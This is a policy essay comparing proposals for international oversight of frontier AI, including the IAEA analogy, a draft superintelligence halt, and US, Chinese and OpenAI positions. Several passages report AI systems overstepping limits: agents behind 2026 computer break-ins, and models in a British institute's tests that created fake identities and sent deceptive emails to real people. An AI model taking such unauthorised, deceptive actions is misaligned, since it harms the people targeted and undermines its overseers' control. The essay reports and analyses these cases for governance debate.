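The IAEA dates from 1957, but the main rule it checks comes from a separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the agency as the means of verifying the commitments states made in the treaty. If states founded an AI agency without first agreeing on limits, its inspectors would have little to check.

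Nuclear safeguards work in four steps:

1. **Declaration.** A state gives the agency a list of its nuclear material and the sites that hold it.
2. **Routine inspection.** Inspectors visit the sites, some at short notice, and compare the records with what they find. They also use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits.
3. **Wider access.** If the information is not good enough, the agency can ask for a special inspection. Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement from 1997 that lets inspectors visit more places and take samples from the environment to look for undeclared work.
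4. **Referral.** The inspectors' findings go to the agency's Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The Board can refer a violation to the Security Council.

Nuclear safeguards work best on material that inspectors can weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors know how much missing material should worry them.

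*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counted 178 of the 193 UN members in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It also cited assessments that the IAEA has been good at building agreement on safeguards and at detecting violations. But according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991, and the IAEA uncovered that programme and Iran's nuclear work partly with help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

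Whether this record is good enough for AI depends on how much harm a single exception could do. The treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states well below what it would otherwise have been, and the world has survived even though some states built weapons anyway. People who fear that a single uncontrolled AI system could kill everyone cannot accept even one exception.

### Where AI differs

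AI capabilities are much harder to measure than nuclear material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of material, while AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to measure. It adds that nuclear inspectors do not have to be as capable as the people they inspect, because they can find plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb. But someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities has to be skilled enough to bring them out, even if the developer or the model hides them.

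Supporters of an AI agency would count computer chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. A chip count gives an upper limit on how much training a country can do, but it does not measure the capabilities of the resulting model.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in which countries most need inspecting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, and they choose which of their civilian sites to open to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most of the agency's work therefore takes place in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI body that exempted the two strongest powers in the same way would miss most frontier development.

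A closer precedent is the arms control treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. One of them, START I, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. No global agency ran those inspections, so the precedent supports a deal between the United States and China more than it supports a new UN organisation.

Great-power support is another difference. Both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, so they backed the safeguards despite the Cold War. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* lists the lack of similar agreement about frontier AI as one of the main criticisms of an "IAEA for AI". It answers that the agency's own safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and became extensive over time.

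That growth was slow. The agency adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons after the 1968 treaty, and gained the Additional Protocol 40 years after its founding. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, doubted that such a pace would suit advanced AI. An AI body could still start with a few uncontroversial checks, but states would have to agree in advance how its powers would grow, because they could not wait for an AI equivalent of Iraq's hidden programme before strengthening it.

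Finally, the nuclear treaty offered something in return for inspections. Stafford and Trager, whose work Maas and Villalobos review, suggest a similar bargain in which the leader in AI shares technology and the countries behind it stop racing. Both sides gain if the countries behind have no hope of catching up, because the leader keeps its lead and the others get access to the technology without the expense of racing. This could appeal to Kenya or Kazakhstan, but it is a poor fit for China, which is close enough to the United States to hope to win.

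Researchers have noticed most of these problems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that most analyses stress the comparison's limits, and several propose combining features of the IAEA with those of bodies for climate science, aviation and joint research. One critic, Stewart, would copy a different part of the agency's work, the missions that assess whether a country's nuclear regulations are adequate. An AI version could help countries build competent regulators without having to measure any model's abilities.

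### What the proposed bodies would ban

Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them by seven functions:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- responding to emergencies
- running joint research
- sharing benefits and access

The UN's Panel and Dialogue now cover the first two, and its network of training centres covers a small part of the last. No international body enforces restrictions on frontier AI.

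The proposals for enforcement differ greatly in how much they would restrict:

| Proposal | What it would ban or license | Who would decide and check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*) | No fixed ban; safety standards for advanced models | An international organisation working with national regulators | Possible import limits, or loss of access to AI technology and computing power |
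| International AI Organization (Trager and others) | No fixed ban; certificates for countries that meet oversight standards | The organisation certifies countries, which regulate their own companies | Trade barriers |
| Enforcement agency (Nindler) | Research that breaks a treaty on safe AI development | An international agency | In extreme cases, force authorised by the Security Council |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) | Uses and behaviours that governments agree are unacceptable | Governments, through an international agreement | Left to the agreement |
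| Draft superintelligence agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*) | A ban on large training runs and some research; licences for medium-sized runs | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body | Sanctions, export controls and, if these fail, disruption of the project |

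Ho and colleagues, who included Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described three levels of monitoring. At the least intrusive level, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. At the second, the organisation checks whether each country has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it enforces them, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. At the most intrusive level, inspectors look for large data centres and visit them. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

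The proposed penalties are modelled on aviation. Countries can refuse flights from places that lack international safety certification, and they could likewise refuse AI products from countries the organisation had not certified. This would put pressure on companies that want to sell abroad. It would have less effect on a developer with a huge home market, and almost none on a government that builds AI for its own use.

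Trager and others would have the organisation certify countries instead of inspecting companies, so that fewer trade secrets would leave the country. They would also extend the trade barriers to countries whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. The weakness is that other states would have to trust each national regulator, which is reasonable when a government wants to restrain its companies but not when it is working with them to win a race in AI.

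The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes prohibitions instead of licences. A company that meets a licence's conditions may go ahead, but no test result would allow it to cross a red line. Suggested red lines include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch and deploying systems that can copy themselves without human permission. The campaign warned of engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation and a loss of meaningful human control, and asked governments for an agreement with strong enforcement by the end of 2026.

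Red lines have a political advantage because rivals can agree to ban something neither wants. They are harder to apply to behaviour nobody intends. A government can order its generals to keep AI away from launch decisions, but a developer may not know that its model can copy itself until the model does so. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

### A draft agreement to halt work towards superintelligence

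Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks). They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until the danger had passed, possibly for decades.

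The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a computer carries out. It sets these limits:

- **Up to 10²² operations:** anyone may train a model without permission.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** developers need approval, and inspectors may monitor the training.
- **Above 10²⁴:** training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.
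- **Models that already exist:** nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train replacements with that much computation. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

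Controlling chips would make the limits enforceable. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be moved to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of this size would therefore be too slow to be useful for training an illegal frontier model, though someone might try to link several.

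Better methods would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability level falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a result that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²², barely enough to require approval. The draft therefore also bans some research on AI methods. States would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

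The United States and China would run the system as the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. Each could veto decisions by the technical body. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, at the site. A French company could therefore need permission from Washington and Beijing to train a model in Paris. The Council could admit other members, but the draft guarantees no place to the UN or to any third country.

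Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a state still worked towards superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the project. The draft treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

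Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. They also accept that the agreement would mean losing useful AI, hurting industry and ending America's lead. The case for accepting these losses depends on their estimate of the danger, but the UN's Panel found that no reliable estimate of extinction risk exists. A government more worried about cyberattacks or engineered viruses could choose an agreement that would sacrifice less, by restricting the AI abilities that enable those threats and leaving most training alone.

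The draft is useful even to people who reject its premise, because it shows how much a full halt would require. A ban on large training runs would not last without limits on research, and those limits would require governments to monitor scientists. Any milder treaty that relied only on limits on computing power would weaken in the same way, and its members would have to keep lowering those limits.

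### The danger of concentrating power

A body that could stop AI projects anywhere would itself be powerful. Maas and Villalobos quote an early proposal by Turchin and others for a UN-backed agency that would be "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". Others have suggested giving one international project a monopoly on the most dangerous AI work, much as the United States proposed for nuclear energy in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected that plan. Dewey suggested an AI version but admitted that it might be politically impossible.

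Howard, another critic in their review, argues that central control over frontier AI would favour companies that are already powerful and criminals willing to steal models, while people who obeyed the rules would lose access. Even well-meant controls would help those companies, because every new competitor would need permission to do what the companies had already done.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their draft, including the central storage of chips and the tracking of researchers. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because between one and ten people might then end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, and note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

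Their reply is convincing only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. To those people, both paths concentrate power, but inspectors are less dangerous than a handful of people with a superintelligent system. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change society slowly would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to prevent a danger they consider unlikely.

The vetoes in the draft would stop the United States and China from using the Council against each other, but would not protect other countries from the two acting together. India and Brazil would have to limit their own AI industries under rules they had no vote on. Developing countries already make this complaint about small groups.

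One way to make an AI body harder to abuse is to divide the powers, as the nuclear system does. IAEA inspectors establish the facts, the Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its obligations, and the Security Council or individual states impose any penalty. An AI body with the same structure could not shut down a laboratory by itself. However, this structure would also make the body easier for the United States or China to ignore, because the great powers can use their Security Council vetoes to shield themselves and their allies.

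### Enforcing existing law first

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the Norwegian and Finnish initiative addresses the wrong problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, welcomed the wish to protect society but said politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He warned a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing EU law and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expected prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions to end the companies' irresponsible behaviour quickly, cash.ch reported.

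This argument is strong when applied to the break-ins of 2026. The victims know which company built the agents and where to find it, and unauthorised access to computers is already a crime in most countries, so a prosecutor can open a case without waiting for a new agency to define a threshold. Maas and Villalobos describe a similar view among many international lawyers, who hold that existing rules on human rights and state responsibility cover AI.

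Spielkamp's penalties would still be hard to impose. Under the AI Act's 3% cap, a company would need a turnover of more than €33 billion before its fine could reach €1 billion. Prison sentences would have to come from criminal law, where proving intent would be a problem. A court might more easily find a company negligent, but that would normally lead to damages, not prison.

Liability also does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company or kill the people who might sue it. A European court can't do much about a secret government project in another country either. The case for a new body is strongest for such projects, because only an agreement between states could give inspectors access to them.

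Governments can enforce existing law while they negotiate a treaty. Fining a company under that law needs no foreign government's consent and need not delay the talks. Court cases could even help negotiators define thresholds, since they can force companies to reveal what they knew and which tests failed. Spielkamp's criticism applies most directly to the Call's European signatories, because those in the EU can already press for firm use of the AI Act against the companies whose agents alarmed them, whatever happens to the institution they have agreed to explore.

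## The United States' case for national rules

The American government rejects the kind of institution that Norway and Finland want states to explore. On 22 September 2026, the day after they launched their call, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said that whoever wins in AI wins overall and that America led China "by a lot". He promised to encourage the technology and have the Department of Justice watch it, according to the extracts in RedState's *Trump* (2026). He wants everyone to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. His term covers all AI, while Scher and colleagues use superintelligence only for systems far more capable than people.

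Kratsios, the White House adviser, repeated the rejection at the Security Council the next day. The technology news site MeriTalk reported that he supported international dialogue but said that sovereign nations, responsible companies and free people, not a global regulator, would secure a prosperous future.

### Elected legislatures

Much of the American case is about who has the right to make rules. Kratsios told the Council that Americans' elected representatives would legislate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. In New Delhi that February, he had said AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

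Unlike UN officials, senators who back a bad AI law can be voted out. Countries also want different things. A country with very few doctors, for example, may reasonably accept more errors from a medical chatbot than Norway would.

The argument would be stronger if Congress had passed a law on frontier AI. At the end of September 2026, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Two House members, Obernolte and Trahan, had drafted a bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that opens with a part on frontier AI. But when Kratsios listed the aims of a national framework in New Delhi, he named child protection, censorship, intellectual property, and the protection of workers, families and communities, and did not include catastrophic risk.

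State legislatures have done more than Congress to regulate AI, and the president has tried to limit them. In December 2025 he signed an order on federal preemption, the principle that national rules override state ones (Lathrop GPM, *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, 2026). Like Congress, the California legislature that passed SB 53 is elected. If the federal government set such laws aside without replacing them, elected lawmakers would have less control over AI.

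### The cost of slowing AI down

American officials also think that a global regulator would delay useful technology. Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, whose potential he said the world had left unrealised for decades. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also feared that governments would adopt central control in the name of safety and then use it for tyranny.

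Delay does harm people. If AI speeds up the discovery of a drug by two years and a rule holds it back for two years, people die whom the drug would have saved. But the nuclear example does not fit a global regulator well, because national authorities license nuclear plants and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards are mostly advisory. If excessive caution held nuclear power back, national rules were mostly responsible.

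Guterres has proposed a framework that would leave each country to choose its own rules, not a global regulator. Kratsios responds that dialogue could drift towards global governance, and the worry has some basis. Supporters of the Norwegian and Finnish call hope that a modest start will lead to an institution with standards and verification, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's powers grew over time. A government that opposes such an institution has a reason to oppose the first steps towards it, though it would then lose the benefits of shared testing and incident reports.

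### The vote against the Panel

The United States objected most fully to the UN's role in February 2026, when it voted against appointing the Panel's members. Its representative began "with sovereignty in mind" and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*).

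The Panel cannot regulate or even recommend policy. Its work also fits the UN Charter, which tasks the organisation with promoting cooperation on economic and social problems. Even the American list of core missions includes peace and security, and an engineered virus would threaten both. Spain's representative replied that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel.

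Strategic competition provides a stronger argument, which American officials usually imply rather than state. Most UN members have no frontier developers, so they could vote for limits that would mainly burden American companies. China would benefit if those limits slowed the United States more than the countries trying to catch up. Rivals could also try to influence the evidence. Ukraine abstained in the vote and objected to the expert nominated by Russia, saying the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank.

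The General Assembly's limited powers and the American veto in the Security Council address much of this concern, and no treaty can bind the United States without its consent. One expert among 40 is also unlikely to control a report. Rivals could still use UN texts to embarrass the United States or to justify restrictions on its companies in other markets, but this would harm the country much less than submitting to a global regulator.

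### How the position has changed since 2024

Two years before the vote, the United States was leading AI diplomacy at the UN. Under President Biden, it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. Kratsios said in New Delhi that American policy began to change at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance tried to shift discussion from safety to opportunity. *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account from the Lexington Institute, reports that Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

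The break is less complete than the speeches suggest. The 2024 resolution was non-binding, and Trump's officials still sign non-binding texts. In the month of the vote on the Panel, they joined China, Russia and Iran in signing one, the New Delhi declaration, MeriTalk reported. They object mainly to permanent bodies and to an emphasis on danger.

The US government has become more involved in AI security at home. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that Trump still preferred light regulation but had clearly intervened more where national security was at stake.

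### Testing and law enforcement

Kratsios told the Council that the United States already had the tools it needed to keep frontier AI safe. Trump had set out many of them in an executive order on 2 June 2026, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The system works as follows:

1. Officials measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, using classified tests.
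2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences.

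Under the same order, the Treasury set out to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Prosecutors must give priority to cases where someone uses AI to break into computers. The order rules out using its testing provisions to require a licence or approval for new models.

This arrangement can move faster than a treaty and keeps details of dangerous abilities away from attackers. But developers can refuse to take part, and the classified tests cover cyberattacks, not biological weapons. Officials asked for models that were nearly ready for launch, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The review would therefore miss failures during development, as would the tests that Norway and Finland want.

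The government discussed the detailed framework with leading companies in August 2026 but did not publish it. Nolan's sources said that it appeared to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. Smaller laboratories feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Kratsios had warned that safety rules would entrench big companies, and critics now made the same complaint about his own government's system. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". In a letter on 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to make the framework public (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

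Secrecy also limits how much the system can help other countries, because a hospital in Kenya, for example, cannot prepare for a danger that only the NSA and a few partners know about.

Tests by another government can find problems in American models too, and American developers can learn from the results. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Nolan reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the count does not measure how they behave in ordinary use.

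### The companies' voluntary code

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers some of what the June order leaves out. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and after release, and to watch for biological and chemical dangers. They also promised to make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They will meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law.

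Trump called the voluntary accord on AI standards "morally binding". "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. AI companies have a motive to expose their rivals' failures, but they cannot see inside each other's laboratories. Trump also said the models were so complex that it was very hard for outsiders to examine them, although the accord relies on outside auditors.

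Internal controls can fail when managers are in a hurry. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. The accord addresses this problem with a board committee that hears directly from the safety teams and auditors, which could help if directors are willing to delay a profitable model. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only regulation, legal liability and an end to the race would reduce the danger.

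A court may soon test how far existing law reaches. OpenAI faces a class action under a Californian computer-fraud law over the break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they win, the American claim that existing law is enough will look stronger, at least for damage a company can afford to pay for.

### Partnerships among market economies

The United States offers other countries trade and technology instead of common safety rules. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. Seven governments signed at launch, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to the American technology think tank ITIF (2026).

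At the group's June 2026 summit, 35 countries signed the Declaration on AI Opportunity. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The declaration prioritises regulation that favours innovation, cooperation on supply chains, and private investment (text in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). It mentions "secure and trusted" AI but includes no promise to test models or report incidents.

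The Declaration is also soft law. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the wider group but notes complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Its members have not all accepted the American view of global rules. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Finland and Norway as members, and three months later the two countries launched their call for control of frontier AI.

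The American offer appeals to developing countries because it addresses money and skills, which their governments ranked first in Geneva. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced a World Bank fund, new AI programmes at several American finance agencies, and a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers who would help countries use AI. He told potential buyers of American infrastructure that they would own what was built for them.

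A buyer that owns its data centre gains real independence in how it uses AI, but no say in how an American company trains the next model. Governments could negotiate for more. Barbados's demand for a way to switch off an AI system would fit into an export contract, and the US government could accept it without recognising any global authority.

### OpenAI's proposal for common standards

OpenAI wants more international cooperation than the White House, but less than Norway or Finland. On 21 September 2026 it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, in which it asks the United States to lead work on global technical standards. The paper's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that nobody should attempt it until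 people could keep control.

OpenAI's proposed standards would give countries common ways to measure progress towards AI self-improvement, assess risks and classify incidents. They would also define when a problem with human oversight should trigger an immediate review. Technical bodies would develop them through the existing network of AI safety institutes, and each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI does not intend the standards to require licences, approval or pre-release checks for models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

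This plan meets several American objections because it creates no regulator, leaves legislation to national parliaments and gives Washington the leading role. OpenAI warned that the alternative was a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*. A government that later wanted stricter rules could also write the common measurements into a binding law.

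OpenAI has a commercial interest in this design. One set of standards is cheaper to follow than a dozen, and without licensing no official could stop a release. The company is also trying to build an automated AI researcher, and a rule that bans fully autonomous self-improvement but permits supervised automation would leave its current plans intact. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they give other governments good reason to want independent experts to write the standards. The institutes that InfoCom lists come from ten countries, including India, Kenya and Britain but not China, so the standards could spread widely without reaching America's main competitor.

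### Harm in other countries

National rules work best when the people who bear a risk can vote on it. Suppose a safety rule would cost Americans $10 billion and prevent $100 billion in expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. About 4% of people live in the United States, so Americans would avoid only $4 billion of that harm. A Congress that counted only their interests would reject the rule, even though the world would gain $90 billion on net. If the expected harm were $1 trillion, the American share would be $40 billion and the rule would pass.

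A country's self-interest can justify strong national rules against the worst disasters, if its legislators believe the warnings. It is a less reliable reason for rules against serious harm that falls mostly on foreigners.

Kratsios replies that other governments should protect their own people. Australia can regulate a chatbot sold to Australians, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in California before an AI agent escapes from a test there. American prosecutors can sometimes help because the main federal hacking law covers many computers abroad, but they can act only after the damage is done.

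Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* pointed out that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic caused by a bioweapon that someone abroad had made with AI's help. The United States could negotiate directly with individual countries instead of through the UN, for instance by agreeing with China on a channel for reporting incidents. Such a deal would respect American sovereignty, but by making it, the United States would concede that national rules are not enough.

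### Whether a lead makes restraint easier

The strongest security argument for racing is that a country far ahead can be careful without being overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this. In the version where every team knows all capabilities, full safety lowers a team's capability by one unit. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took any more care, the runner-up could overtake it by taking less, and would think the risk worth taking.

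With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.8 cuts that chance to 20%. If the lead stays at 0.2, halving enmity lowers the chance from 80% to 60%.

A bigger lead therefore lowers the risk only if the leader uses it to improve safety. Yeni Safak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reported that Trump said America was ahead "by a lot", but that he promised not to stifle growth and Kratsios saw no reason to pause, even though such a lead would allow a slower pace. Critics think this reasoning can never lead to restraint. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating American primacy as a matter of national security allows the government to present any slowdown as dangerous.

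Describing AI development as a winner-take-all race may also increase enmity. If China's leaders believe that second place means permanent defeat, they have more reason to cut corners, and Nonzero warned that they might even attack American AI development as the race neared its end. Washington can answer that China would compete no matter what American presidents said, and that a promise to slow down together is worth little if one side can secretly break it. A government that believes this has reason to seek a lead as protection in case a rival cheats.

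The size of the American lead over China is uncertain, and it matters to both sides of this argument. The United States has far more computing power, but Nolan described Chinese open-weight models as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. American officials could help measure the gap by running those models through the same cyber tests they use at home. If the gap proved large, they could let American developers use part of it for longer safety testing, without a treaty or a UN vote.

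## China's case for UN authority and a new organisation

China, the main rival in that race, takes nearly the opposite view on who should make the rules. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and other new technologies. He asked governments to protect every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and to "avoid overstretching the concept of national security". Chinese officials usually use that phrase to refer to American limits on the sale of advanced chips.

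China bases its position on the equality of states. If AI will shape every economy, a country that cannot buy chips or use good models today may stay poorer for decades, and China argues that a few governments have no right to impose that outcome on the rest. It also argues that trade barriers make the world less safe. Fu warned the Council in September that exclusive technology groups would split technical standards and leave systems incompatible, dpa-AFX reported. This is a fair point about safety as well as trade, since two blocs that test models differently could not easily rely on each other's warnings.

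### How the position developed

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, supported a central coordinating role for the UN. SCMP's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’* quotes his warning about the technology in its title.

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative three months later, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The initiative, a short statement of principles, says that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that none should form exclusive groups to hold others back. It also says that people should always keep control of AI and that governments should set up testing based on levels of risk. China also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

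In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the Biden administration supported it. The resolution asks richer countries to help poorer ones with AI skills and infrastructure, and calls for a non-discriminatory business environment. This wording lets China criticise export controls without naming them, but it does not oblige any government to lift them. China and Zambia later formed a group of countries at the UN to follow up on the resolution. In May 2026 China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the group that AI governance had to keep pace with the times (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

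The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is more detailed. In the translation of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it describes AI as a possible international public good that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. Most of its 13 points concern development, including infrastructure, data, industry and training. One point, on safety, recommends risk assessments, testing, stricter management of riskier systems, and shared information on threats. The plan is voluntary, so governments are not obliged to follow the safety point.

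China was more confrontational at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Fu accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge, dpa-AFX reported. He said that every state was entitled to choose AI products based on its needs and the market, and that nobody should force countries to take sides, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). On safety, he asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with risks from AI itself and from its use. He also wanted governments to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI, and technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight.

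This last demand separates China from the United States, which prefers a voluntary code for its leading developers. China claims an equal right to develop AI, but it has not proposed an exchange like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which pairs access to peaceful technology with inspections. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays needs no foreign inspector, but the chips in its data centre could also help to train a dangerous model, and a country that sells chips cannot know how a buyer will use them. If states could check the largest training runs, they would find it harder to justify keeping chips from everyone in a rival country.

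China does not always follow its own advice on national security either. In 2025 it cited security when it tightened export controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons.

### How the World AI Cooperation Organization is meant to work

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) when he opened the Shanghai conference that issued the Action Plan, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A year later, on 16 July 2026, China and 28 other states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the agreement article by article. The organisation has four purposes:

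- to develop AI that puts people first and is available to everyone
- to expand cooperation and create open, non-discriminatory conditions for developing AI
- to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI
- to deal jointly with AI's risks and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI

The new organisation's functions are mostly practical. It will match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, support training and research, and encourage open-source development. It will also help members align their strategies, rules and technical standards, and work with the UN and other organisations. Like the UN's Panel and Dialogue, it deals only with civilian AI.

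WAICO has no stated power to test models, inspect companies or punish members. It could help 38 governments write similar safety standards, but it could not check whether a laboratory was following them. Magliveras thinks it might still produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. This seems optimistic, because the agreement gives it the job of coordinating national rules, and governments rarely accept that such wording allows others to legislate for them. WAICO's decision-making Council can create subsidiary bodies, so members could add a group to test models, but the group would depend on companies and governments for access.

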